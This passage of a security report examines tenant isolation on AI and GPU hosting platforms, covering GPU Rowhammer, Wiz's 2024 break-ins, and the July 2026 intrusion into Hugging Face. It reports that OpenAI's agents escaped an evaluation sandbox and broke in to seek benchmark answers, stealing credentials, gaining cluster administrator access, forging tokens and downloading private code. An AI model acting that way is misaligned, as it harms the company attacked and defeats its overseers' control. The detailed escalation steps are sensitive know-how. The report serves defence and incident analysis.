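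On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the card until the card was reset. If a cloud provider took 0.3 hours to recover each time, the machine would be unavailable for almost 23% of the day.

Both kinds of error could also give an attacker root access on the host. After detecting an error, the card kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the attack if the IOMMU was off. An attack using the undetected kind worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable weak spots took about four days, but the attack itself then took less than two minutes.

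The paper shows the attack working with error correction enabled only on the A6000, though The Next Web reports this for all four cards in the study. The other three cards were rented, and the provider did not let customers enable error correction, so rented cards may lack even this protection. The researchers found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the memory in most server GPUs. A better attack may still cause flips on those cards, just as a better attack got past error correction.

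OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, summarises Nvidia's advice from August 2026 that operators use error correction and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and review how they share GPUs. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

### Partitions, whole cards and confidential computing

The cheapest way to share a GPU is to let programs take turns, usually for a fraction of a second each. Their data stays in the same memory, so the driver has to keep it separate. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides some server cards into hardware partitions, each with its own memory channels. GPUHammer's attack on another user's model requires both users' data to be in the same memory bank, which MIG prevents. Lin and colleagues expect MIG to stop the attack but did not test it. GPUBreach's developers did not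 test MIG either, because it is mainly available on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack.

Customers with separate MIG partitions still share the host's kernel, driver and Container Toolkit if they run in ordinary containers. CVE-2025-23266 would have let any of them take over the host.

An operator can also pass a whole GPU through to a customer's virtual machine. The driver then runs in the customer's own kernel, and the IOMMU limits the card to that virtual machine's memory. The driver corruption attack in GPUBreach should therefore give the attacker root only on a virtual machine they already control, although GPUBreach did not test this arrangement. Before giving the card to another customer, the operator has to clear its memory and check that nobody has altered its firmware.

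Confidential computing protects the customer from the operator. The hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that neither the host's administrators nor an intruder who has taken over the host can read it. This is useful for a company that wants to run a private model on someone else's computers. Nvidia's version assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single confidential virtual machine. However, Lin and colleagues cite research in which data leaked through the connection between the processor and the GPU. Confidential computing also cannot help if the customer loads a malicious model, because the hostile code then runs inside the protected machine along with the secrets.

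### Quick, cheap GPU jobs for anonymous users

Isolation is hardest for a service that lets anyone with an email address run a container on a GPU within seconds and pay only for the time used. The safest arrangement would give each job a fresh virtual machine and a whole GPU. If a job took 10 seconds, and clearing the GPU, starting the virtual machine and loading the driver took another 30, the GPU would do useful work only 25% of the time. With an ordinary container that starts in one second, it would do useful work about 91% of the time, so the safer service would cost more than three times as much per job.

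Keeping virtual machines ready with GPUs attached would avoid the wait, but the provider would earn nothing from those GPUs until a job arrived. Running several of a customer's jobs in one virtual machine would mean waiting only once, though this helps little if most customers send only one job. MIG lets several virtual machines share a GPU, but it requires expensive server GPUs.

Short jobs make some attacks harder. GPUThor took days to find the weak spots on one card, and these differ from card to card. A platform that ended jobs after a few minutes and assigned cards at random would make this search much slower, although nobody seems to have tested how much. It could also watch for sudden increases in memory errors, but the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and errors the card misses do not trigger its repair records. Time limits would not protect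 against the toolkit flaws, which attackers could exploit while the container was starting.

Knowing who its customers are can help a platform defend its shared machines. During the Copy Fail response, Daytona stopped accepting new users until it had patched all its machines, so that attackers could not open accounts to exploit the flaw. A platform could also reserve its fastest shared GPUs for customers whose identity it has verified and put everyone else in slower virtual machines. If it allows anonymous accounts on the shared GPUs, an attacker it blocks can return under a new name, as the publishers of fake models did on Hugging Face.

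## Keeping customers and credentials apart

Tenant separation means that one customer of a platform cannot read, change or disrupt another customer's work by any route. It is broader than isolation, which only keeps code inside its own container or virtual machine. Isolated code can still reach another customer's work through something the two customers share, such as a message queue, an internal network, a registry (a store of finished container images) or a credential that opens both customers' files.

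Suppose two customers run their models in separate virtual machines that nobody can escape from, but both machines use the same password to collect jobs from one queue. Either customer's code can request the other's jobs from the queue. A stronger virtual machine would not prevent this, because the code inside it must still be able to contact the queue.

### Three break-ins from 2024

In reports from 2024, Wiz described how its researchers broke into three hosting services by running code that the services allowed. Wiz told the operators about the flaws before publishing them.

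Wiz researchers copied the language model GPT-2, changed its pickle file so that loading it would run their code, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. They then tried the model through the Inference API, which lets people use a model without installing anything. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users relied on the format.

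The code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. From there, the researchers could query the instance metadata service and obtain the node's cloud identity. They needed the cluster's name to turn this identity into a Kubernetes credential. A few guesses failed, but the node's default rights let them look up the cluster's machines, which had the name in a label. The resulting credential let them list the cluster's pods and read secrets that could have given them further access.

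Any program in the pod could get the node's identity by requesting it. Wiz calls the attack a container escape, although the steps it describes didn't use a flaw in the container or the kernel. Wiz says it could have gained access to other customers' models, but does not show its researchers opening one.

The Wiz researchers found a separate problem in Spaces. They made little progress from inside a running application because its environment was restricted, so they put their code in the application's build instructions. The build machine was connected to an internal registry that also held other customers' images, and the researchers could download or overwrite any of them. An attacker could have used this access to replace another customer's application, though Wiz does not report doing so.

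Wiz recommended restricting the metadata service and requiring a login for the registry. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues and had put stronger barriers around the areas where models run, but it gave no details. It continued to accept pickle files, calling this a middle ground between banning them and doing nothing.

Replicate packages each model as a container, so Wiz could upload one with its own code. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, two protections worked: the container had no special privileges on the node, and its pod had no service account, so the code could not use the cluster's control interface.

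However, the pod also contained a trusted Replicate program called director, which gave the model its instructions and communicated with the rest of the platform. Director had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue in Redis, an in-memory database. Wiz did not have the queue's password, but containers in the same pod share a network, and its container had network privileges that let it read director's traffic and insert commands into the connection.

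The queue held requests from many customers. Each entry included the customer's prompt and could include an address for notifications about the answer. Wiz tampered only with a request from a second account of its own. It changed the address, received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that it could alter the answer.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain that Replicate's engineers knew director's traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it. The engineers had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz first reported the flaw and less than a day after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the network privileges from all model containers, which was enough to stop the attack. Since 20 February, it has also encrypted all internal traffic from the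 pods that run models. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The third target is AI Core, a service from the business-software company SAP. Customers use it to train models on data they keep elsewhere, so it stores keys to their other cloud accounts. A customer submits a description of a training job, and the service starts a pod to run it.

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the researchers bypassed the network restrictions on their pod. A proxy in the pod blocked most access to the internal network, but the network rules exempted the proxy's own traffic. The admission controller, which accepts or rejects the settings of new pods, blocked the researchers from running as root but allowed any other user number, including the proxy's. Code running under that number could contact the internal network freely.

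Several services on that network trusted anyone who could reach them:

- A logging service revealed the AWS keys it used for storage.
- Six shared file systems required no password. They contained code and training data, in folders labelled by customer number.
- The server for an old version of Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes, revealed passwords for SAP's internal registry. It also let the researchers install a program with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

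With those rights, an attacker could have read other customers' stored cloud keys. Wiz demonstrated this with the keys in its own account. It also listed the contents of other customers' folders, but reports that the research compromised no customer data.

SAP made its first fix on 16 February 2024, but Wiz bypassed it 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May, 111 days after the first report.

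| | Hugging Face | Replicate | SAP AI Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted way in | A pickle model, or a Space's build instructions | A model container | A training job |
| Wrong assumption | Customers' code cannot get the node's identity or misuse the registry | A model cannot see director's traffic | Only trusted programs can reach internal services |
| Within reach | Cluster secrets and other customers' application images | Many customers' prompts and answers | Customers' files and cloud keys, and the whole cluster |
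| Fix | Stronger barriers around running models | Fewer network privileges, then encryption | Several patches and new secrets |
| Not shown | Reading another customer's model or replacing an image | Changing a stranger's request | Using another customer's keys |

All three platforms let customers run code, so the failures were in what that code could reach. Each platform had at least one barrier that worked. Finished Spaces ran in a restricted environment, Replicate's pod had no cluster account, and SAP's admission controller did not allow root. The services behind these barriers had little protection of their own. Wiz concludes that SAP could have limited a complete takeover to a minor incident by protecting its internal services separately.

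The three cases do not show how common such weaknesses were, because one team at Wiz chose the targets and doesn't list any services that withstood its tests. But the operators confirmed the flaws, and the flaws differed too much for a single bad default to explain them all.

### The intrusion into Spaces

On 31 May 2024, about eight weeks after Wiz published its findings, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected a real intrusion into Spaces. The intruder may have read some of the secrets users had stored there. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* explains that secrets are values, such as access tokens and API keys, that an application needs but its owner doesn't want to write into the code.

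Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) does not give the number of victims or the cause, so there is no good reason to link the intrusion to the registry flaw that Wiz had found. TechTarget called the leak the second exposure of Hugging Face tokens in six months, after the one Lasso discovered. But the two were different kinds of failure, because developers had published the tokens that Lasso found, while Spaces users had stored theirs where Hugging Face recommended.

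Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that were among the secrets and emailed their owners. It could not revoke keys to other companies' services, so it advised users to replace every key they had stored. It also began protecting the secrets with a key management service, which keeps encryption keys apart from the data they encrypt, so someone who copies only the stored data cannot read it. But an application still receives its secrets in readable form when it runs, so this does not protect them from hostile code inside the application.

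Hugging Face abolished organisation-wide tokens and made fine-grained ones the default. By 2026 it offered organisations more ways to avoid using an employee's personal token for automated work. Its *Hub documentation* describes service accounts that belong to the organisation and have tokens limited to its resources. Anyone who finds leaked tokens can cancel them in bulk by submitting them to Hugging Face, without logging in.

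### Similar findings in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the security firm GitGuardian found a comparable flaw in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, programs that connect AI applications to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol standard. Smithery builds each server from its author's files, and the author specifies which folder to use. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the author's project, so GitGuardian could select the build machine's home folder and read a credential stored there.

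Smithery used the credential to store finished images at Fly.io, the cloud company that ran its servers. But the credential also let its holder run commands on the machines of 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian recorded traffic to one server and found a client's API key in it. Fly.io uses hardware virtualisation to separate its machines, but this didn't protect them from someone with a credential for all of them. Smithery replaced the credential within a day of the report and finished the fix a day later. GitGuardian found no evidence of an attack.

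*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes Wiz's return to Replicate and a break-in at DigitalOcean, both through the flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that was fixed in 2024. At Replicate, the researchers escaped to the node and found the central queue's password in its files. Encrypting the queue's traffic could not help once they had the password. At DigitalOcean, they found Kubernetes credentials on the node that let them list 727 nodes and read stored secrets. In both cases, a flaw on one machine endangered customers on other machines because the node held credentials that worked far beyond it.

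Large cloud providers had related problems in 2026. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python library for Google's Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the library built a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker could create the bucket first and receive the customer's model.

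Google's service read the uploaded file about 2.5 seconds later. In that time, Unit 42's program replaced it with a malicious pickle file, whose code ran when the customer deployed the model. The code then obtained a token from the metadata service. This token gave read access to models from other deployments in the same tenant project, a Google-owned project that hosts the customer's running models. Unit 42 does not report reaching models outside that project. The attack also required the customer to have no default bucket in that region yet. Google added random characters to the bucket name in March and an ownership check in April.

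Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that a customer's AI agent on Vertex AI could obtain the credentials of its default identity and use them to read every storage bucket in the customer's project, along with some of Google's private container images. XM Cyber, another security firm, found two other ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over powerful Vertex AI identities.

Amazon's toolkit for AgentCore, its agent service, automatically created roles with similarly broad permissions. Unit 42 found that an agent with such a role could download the container images of all other agents in the same AWS account. One image contained its agent's memory identifier, the only other thing an attacker needed to read or change that agent's conversations. AWS replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

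The pattern has therefore persisted, although the amount of access exposed has varied widely. Smithery's credential covered nearly everything Smithery hosted. The AgentCore permissions applied only within one customer's AWS account, so they did not let AWS customers read each other's data. But a company that runs agents for its own clients in a single account would lose the separation between those clients. None of these reports describes an attack by criminals, but they show that even Google and Amazon, which have long experience of keeping customers apart, gave customers' code broader permissions than it needed.

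### Limiting credentials

The simplest way to protect a node's identity is to block customers' code from the metadata service. Amazon also offers a hardened version of the service. The original answers any plain web request, so an attacker who can trick a server into fetching an address may obtain the server's credentials. The hardened version first requires a session token, which a program gets with a different kind of request that a tricked server usually can't make.

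A session token does not stop code already running on the machine, because that code can request a token too. AgentCore did not require tokens, which Unit 42 considered dangerous for ordinary agents, since they might contain a web flaw, but less important for the code interpreter, which is meant to run any code. AWS has required session tokens for newly deployed agents since 14 February 2026.

Wiz recommended combining the newer version with a hop limit. Each network packet carries a counter that falls by one whenever a machine forwards it, and the network discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. With a limit of one, the service's reply carrying the session token can reach a program running directly on the node but not a container with its own virtual network, which is one hop further away. A pod that uses the node's network directly can still receive the reply, so the operator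 has to forbid that setting for untrusted work.

Workers still need some credentials, but a trusted service can issue new ones for each job, limited to what that job requires. For example, a worker that previews a dataset could receive a credential that lasts ten minutes and only allows it to read that dataset and save one preview. Hostile code could steal the credential but couldn't use it to open anyone else's data.

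AgentCore gives its virtual machines a narrow credential for uploading logs, a pre-signed link whose cryptographic signature covers the file's location. Changing the location invalidates the signature. Unit 42 could obtain the link from inside the code interpreter, but the link allowed uploads only to that location.

Short-lived credentials help less if an intruder still controls the worker, because the intruder can wait for the next job and take its credentials too. Replacing the worker after each job limits this. The service that issues the credentials also becomes a valuable target, so it must run where customers' code cannot reach it.

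In Kubernetes, operators can turn off the automatic service-account token for pods that do not use the control interface, and give the account no rights in case someone obtains a token anyway. This worked at Replicate, where Wiz could not use the control interface from the pods. Operators must also protect the node's separate identity, as Hugging Face's case shows. On managed services, customers may have to do this themselves. Google recommends that they replace a Vertex AI agent's default identity with their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs.

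### Limiting networks and shared stores

A Kubernetes network policy lists which pods may communicate with each other. A sensible policy for untrusted work blocks all connections except the few a job needs. Policies apply to whole pods, so a policy could not have separated Replicate's model from director, because both ran in the same pod. The operator should also enforce the rules outside the customer's pod. SAP's rules depended partly on a proxy inside the customer's pod, and a customer's program could impersonate that proxy.

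An egress allowlist permits outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. This makes it harder for hostile code to send out stolen data or receive instructions, but name lookups are easy to overlook. Before a program can contact a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a name server, which may forward the request to a server that the site's owner runs. If an attacker runs that second server, hostile code can send it stolen data hidden in the requested name, and the server's reply can carry instructions back.

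Unit 42 used DNS lookups to send data out of AgentCore's code interpreter in sandbox mode, which AWS had described as having no external access. AWS then changed its description and advised customers who need complete isolation to use a private network, where they can add a DNS firewall. In a later test by the blog haitmg.pl, sandbox mode no longer looked up two outside websites but still looked up four of Amazon's own services. This was one person's test, and results may differ in other regions or accounts.

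Attackers can also send stolen data to approved destinations. The credential-stealing program that JFrog found, for example, sent its data to Hugging Face. An operator can block uploads to such sites, and can allow particular storage locations instead of a whole storage service.

Builds and running workloads need different registry permissions. A build has to save its own image but has no reason to change anyone else's. A running workload only has to read its image, so the operator can deny it write access. Google restricted writes this way in Vertex AI, where the agents' default identity could read private Google images but, as Google confirmed to Unit 42, could not alter the ones used in production. The flaw therefore exposed Google's code without letting an attacker tamper with other customers' software. Read access can still do damage, as the memory identifier in the AgentCore image shows,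 so workloads should be able to read only the images they run.

The strongest of these controls is to run untrusted work in its own cluster, and preferably its own cloud account. Wiz argues that Kubernetes makes it too easy to connect the control plane (the operator's management software) with the data plane (where customers' code runs). In SAP's cluster, a customer's pod could reach the server that installed software for the whole service. If that server had been in another account, with no open route between the two accounts, bypassing the proxy would not have been enough to reach it.

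This arrangement costs more, because each cluster needs its own monitoring, updates and spare capacity. It also doesn't separate customers who share the untrusted cluster, so the platform still needs the other controls. The benefit disappears if a worker can obtain credentials for the other clusters. In July 2026, the intruder at Hugging Face collected cloud and cluster credentials after taking over a dataset worker, and then moved into several internal clusters.

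## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Over one weekend, they went from uploading a dataset, which any user can do, to downloading the company's private source code.

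Hugging Face and OpenAI have published three main accounts of the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026, before the company knew who the attacker was. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, and OpenAI released a technical report in August. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI was running the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full abilities.

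Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Most accounts round this to 17,600. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In the table below, the times for the node and the clusters come from noze's summary, and the other times come from OpenAI.

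| When (UTC) | What the agents gained | The boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 users' access tokens | Only an account's owner can act through it |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A dataset worker's local files and secrets | A dataset can refer only to its own data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Code running on a worker | Dataset settings are data and never run |
| Later on 11 July | The cloud identity of the worker's node | A pod cannot act as its node |
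| 11 July, 19:53 | Root on a node | A pod cannot take over its host |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator rights on two clusters | Access to one cluster does not open another |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code | Only the company's own devices can reach it |

### A dataset that exposed the worker's secrets

The 14 tokens were in a public Hugging Face dataset, and all still gave write access to their owners' accounts. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. Hugging Face's search for leaked tokens had not disabled either set. The stolen tokens were probably the least important part of the intrusion, because anyone can open an account and upload a dataset.

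The first serious failure involved HDF5, a file format that older Keras models and many scientific datasets use. An HDF5 file normally holds its own data, but a feature called external raw storage lets it refer to data in another file. The agents uploaded a dataset whose files pointed to files on the machine that would open them. When the agents requested a preview, Hugging Face's worker read those local files and returned their contents as if they were the first rows of the dataset, three minutes after the upload.

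The worker was a confused deputy, since it had permission to read those files and the agents did not. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, a company that sells credential security, reports that the agents obtained the worker's environment settings, including Amazon cloud keys and a permanent password for an internal database. They also got two files of the worker's source code, which showed how it turned a dataset's settings into actions. The agents had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines.

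The agents had first tried to make the worker fetch remote addresses, including that of the instance metadata service. Hugging Face's datasets library rejected all of them because they were not on its list of permitted addresses. But the library ran this check only before fetching something from a remote address, so it did not run when the worker opened a local file. Restricting the worker's outgoing traffic would not have stopped this leak either, because the secrets went out in a preview that the worker was supposed to send.

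*HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, from the HDF Group, which maintains the format, argues that this was not an HDF5 vulnerability. External raw storage has been a documented feature since version 1.0.0, and the library reads files with the permissions of the program using it. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, advises services that accept untrusted files to reject external storage unless they need it, and to be equally careful with plugins and links to other files. He also wants HDF5 to have a mode for untrusted files that denies access to outside resources by default.

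Such a mode would be an improvement, because a developer who adds HDF5 support to a preview service may not know about external storage. Heber also recommends giving the reading program minimal access to files, but this would have done less to protect the worker's secrets. A Linux program can normally read its own environment variables even when its access to other files is restricted, so the operator has to keep secrets out of those variables.

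The HDF Group's argument does not cover a second technique that OpenAI reports. On the afternoon of 11 July, an agent used another HDF5 file to make a worker return a small piece of its memory from beyond the data it should have read. This technique exploited a memory error rather than a documented feature, but OpenAI does not say which software contained the error.

### From dataset settings to running code

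The agents were able to run code because of a flaw in the handling of dataset settings. Hugging Face's workers use fsspec, a Python library that gives programs one way to read many kinds of storage. It can assemble a file from pieces of other files, following a description that gives the position of each piece. The agents put a Jinja2 template where the description should have had a number. The software evaluated the template without restrictions, so the template could run any Python code. SGLang and llama-cpp-python had also evaluated chat templates without restrictions.

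OpenAI dates the first confirmed command on a worker to 16:07 on 11 July, more than eleven hours after the first leak of secrets. By then the agents had read source code that probably helped them find the template flaw. They eventually ran code on 41 dataset workers.

Delinea considers the earlier file leak more instructive, because security teams usually treat a flaw that only reads files as less urgent than one that runs code. It proposes treating such a flaw as at least as damaging as the loss of every credential the program holds. The rule is useful, but every later step on the cluster started from the running code, so the file leak alone would probably have led to a smaller incident.

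### From one worker to several clusters

The agents' code could query the instance metadata service from inside a worker's pod and get the node's temporary cloud credentials. Wiz had done the same in 2024 through Hugging Face's Inference API, and Hugging Face said at the time that it had resolved the issues. But noze reports that Hugging Face did not block pods across the whole cluster from reaching the metadata service until after the 2026 intrusion. The earlier fix may have covered only the Inference API.

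The node's identity gave little access by itself. An agent running GPT-5.6 obtained it on one worker and could read information about that node and its pod, but Kubernetes refused its requests for broader listings and for stored secrets. An agent running the research model got further by using the node's identity to request new tokens for a different service account. Nodes need this ability to supply tokens to the pods they run. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that such requests are therefore hard to tell from normal traffic.

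The account belonged to the storage driver, the component that connects disks to pods. Hugging Face had given the account permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission policy rejected pods with full privileges or access to the host's disk. The agent created such a pod and became root on the node. Either a narrower role for the driver or an admission policy against such pods would have blocked this step.

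Sources differ on how many nodes the agents took over. OpenAI confirms root access on "at least one" node. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* gives eleven, based on Hugging Face's timeline. The figures are compatible, and eleven is probably closer to the truth because Hugging Face could examine the nodes directly.

With root on a node and tokens for powerful accounts, the agents could read the cluster's stored secrets. One object contained 136 keys, and Delinea quotes Hugging Face as writing that "everything that follows" came from reading it. Encrypting the stored secrets could not have prevented this. As trackr.live explains, Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, and the agents had such accounts.

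One of the 136 keys was the credential for an internal access broker, a service that connects staff and programs to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for many clusters and had put the credential's account in the Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. The agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the broker listed about 54 destinations.

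OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the extent of this access differently. OpenAI reports that its agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster, which they used to list what was there, and created a privileged pod in another. According to Delinea, Hugging Face found the same pattern of access on every cluster that accepted the shared credential, and the agents reached most of them. Hugging Face is better placed to know what happened on its own clusters, although administrator access to a cluster does not mean the agents changed anything there.

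OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to having administrator and host-level access across several clusters. The time depends on which events mark the start and end. OpenAI puts the first confirmed command at 16:07 and the use of the broker credential around midnight, about eight hours later. The agents then created pods in other clusters early the next morning. Delinea puts the theft of a pod's service-account token at 10:10 on 11 July, and noze puts the use of the broker credential at 22:43, which would put the two events about twelve and a half hours apart.

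### Private code and data

Hugging Face's source code was behind a virtual private network (VPN) that only approved devices could join. One of the stolen keys could add new devices, and the agents used it 181 times to enrol machines they controlled. This got them past the network restrictions around the code, and they used other stolen credentials to download four private repositories.

They also had permission to change some of the code. On 13 July, an agent modified a private repository, proposed the change in a draft pull request and triggered the company's automated build system. Hugging Face never merged the change, and nothing from it reached a release. The summary by noze says that a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which conflicts with OpenAI's description. Both accounts are consistent with no unauthorised change having shipped.

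The agents also stole a signing key, which they could use to make their own valid identity tokens. A stolen token eventually expires, but someone with the key can keep making new ones until every service stops trusting the key. trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in a separate service that signs tokens without revealing it. That service must also check what it signs, because an intruder who could get it to sign anything could forge tokens without stealing the key.

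Delinea reports that the agents were seen using the forged tokens to read only their own private datasets, but OpenAI later reported that an agent used one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, an older benchmark related to ExploitGym. OpenAI's version is more likely to be right on this point, because the company had the agents' own records and published its report after Hugging Face's.

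### What Hugging Face found untouched

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. Its published packages and container images matched their expected contents. The intrusion therefore probably did not put malicious files into models that people already trusted.

The agents read the internal database that supports dataset previews, but its audit log showed no changes from the affected nodes, and network records showed no bulk copying from it. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with the benchmarks. It also reported that the agents had accessed records of searches people had made in dataset previews.

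Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the lack of bulk copying from one database does not mean that nothing left the company. OpenAI's report confirms that a lot did, including the four repositories, private dataset files, and credentials for several cloud services and the company's internal messaging system.

Dubach reports that some of Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents also limited the damage by testing destructive cloud commands only in a mode that checks whether a command would succeed without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same access who wanted to cause damage could have done far more, so the limited harm is not good evidence that the remaining defences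 were sufficient.

### How the account changed

Hugging Face published its first disclosure three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still investigating. Later reports changed or added to it on several points.

| Subject | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July and later corrections | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An autonomous agent system using an unknown model | OpenAI's agents | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
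| Way in | A dataset loader that ran remote code, and a template flaw | An HDF5 file that exposed local files, and the template flaw | The same two, and an HDF5 memory error |
| Credentials | Several | 136 keys in one object, and others | Adds cloud, messaging and dozens of outside companies' keys |
| Customer data | Under review | Five datasets | Describes a 731-megabyte private file |
| Source code | Not mentioned | A few repositories, with some write access | Four private repositories downloaded |

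The later account of how the attacker got in matters to other operators because it shows that a data file can expose a platform's secrets even if the platform accepts no scripts. A reader of the first disclosure might have concluded that disabling dataset scripts would prevent a similar attack, but trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* notes that Hugging Face's datasets library had already dropped support for them in July 2025.

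Hugging Face also corrected its second report. It clarified that the campaign had lasted four and a half days, only two and a half of them inside its systems. On 30 July, it replaced a claim that the five datasets contained the benchmark's answers with a statement that they appeared to be connected to the benchmark.

Most of the evidence still comes from the two companies involved. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation by Swarm traces in September, provides some support. The researchers found the agents' programs and Hugging Face keys on public web pages. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched those in its own investigation and that it had revoked the keys in July. It had not known about these pages, which had been public for more than two months, so the keys were no longer dangerous only because it had already revoked them.

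### An alert that did not wake anyone

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from the many harmless ones. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited this system with discovering the intrusion by connecting several signals. The second report added that the system had failed to raise the alert's severity or page the engineers on call. The company had therefore detected the attack but lost time before acting on it. (The summary by noze says that the signals were never connected, but Delinea, Hatagale and trackr.live all report that they were.)

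The timing probably made this worse, since the agents took over the clusters late on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access and about 58 hours after the first worker had leaked its secrets. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents were inside for about three days before detection, which is slightly longer than this timeline allows.

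It took Hugging Face another week to learn who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

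### Investigating with an open-weight model

Hugging Face needed to know quickly which credentials the agents had taken, but the records contained more than 17,000 actions, too many for people to read in time. It first tried commercial models over the internet, sending them real attack commands and asking what the commands did, but the models' safety systems blocked many of the requests. Hatagale names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

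Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, so it did not have to send stolen credentials to anyone else. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The model also helped decode stored data, which revealed about four times as many exposed secrets as a simple text search, including keys that Hugging Face might otherwise have left in use.

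Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that defenders under attack need powerful models "within hours or even minutes". Hugging Face benefits commercially from open models, but its advice to choose and test a model for this work before an incident is sound. The company says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A provider that sees only an attack command cannot easily tell whether the sender is investigating it or planning to use it. Providers could approve known security teams in advance. This would solve the problem of refusals, but the teams would still have to send stolen credentials to the provider.

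### Fixes

Hugging Face closed both routes through its dataset processing. It also blocked all pods from the instance metadata service, gave the access broker a separate credential for each cluster, and tightened its rules on which pods a cluster will accept. Forkast reports that the company replaced all credentials and rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch. It had to rebuild the cluster because the agents had set up pods that restarted each other, so deleting them individually might have left some running. According to Mexico Business News, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure in total.

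The changes inside the cluster are likely to matter more than the repairs to dataset processing, because somebody will probably find another way to misuse a file that the workers have to open. Delinea considers the block on the metadata service the most valuable change, since it makes it harder for code in a pod to obtain the node's credentials. But the agents also had the worker's service-account token and the secrets in its environment settings, so that block alone might not have contained them. The separate broker credentials address the worst outcome more directly, because a stolen credential should now give access to only one cluster.

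### Was AI the cause?

OpenAI called the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and a "critical shift" in security. Hugging Face stressed in its first disclosure that an autonomous system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the attack "very sophisticated".

Many security practitioners give more weight to ordinary mistakes. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that nearly everything OpenAI attributes to the models' capability also depended on their environment. Horatau writes mostly about OpenAI's own systems, but Delinea makes a similar case about Hugging Face's. It divides the attack into twelve steps and finds that in ten the agents only read something, usually a credential, and in the other two they made tokens from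 what they had already read. It says a human attacker could have exploited the same excessive permissions.

The practitioners better explain why the agents got as far as they did. OpenAI describes the systems the agents attacked as "hardened", but any pod could query the metadata service, and one shared credential gave access to many clusters. Wiz's researchers had followed the first part of a similar route at Hugging Face in 2024 without AI agents. If Hugging Face had limited the storage driver's role and used separate broker credentials, the same agents would have had a much harder task.

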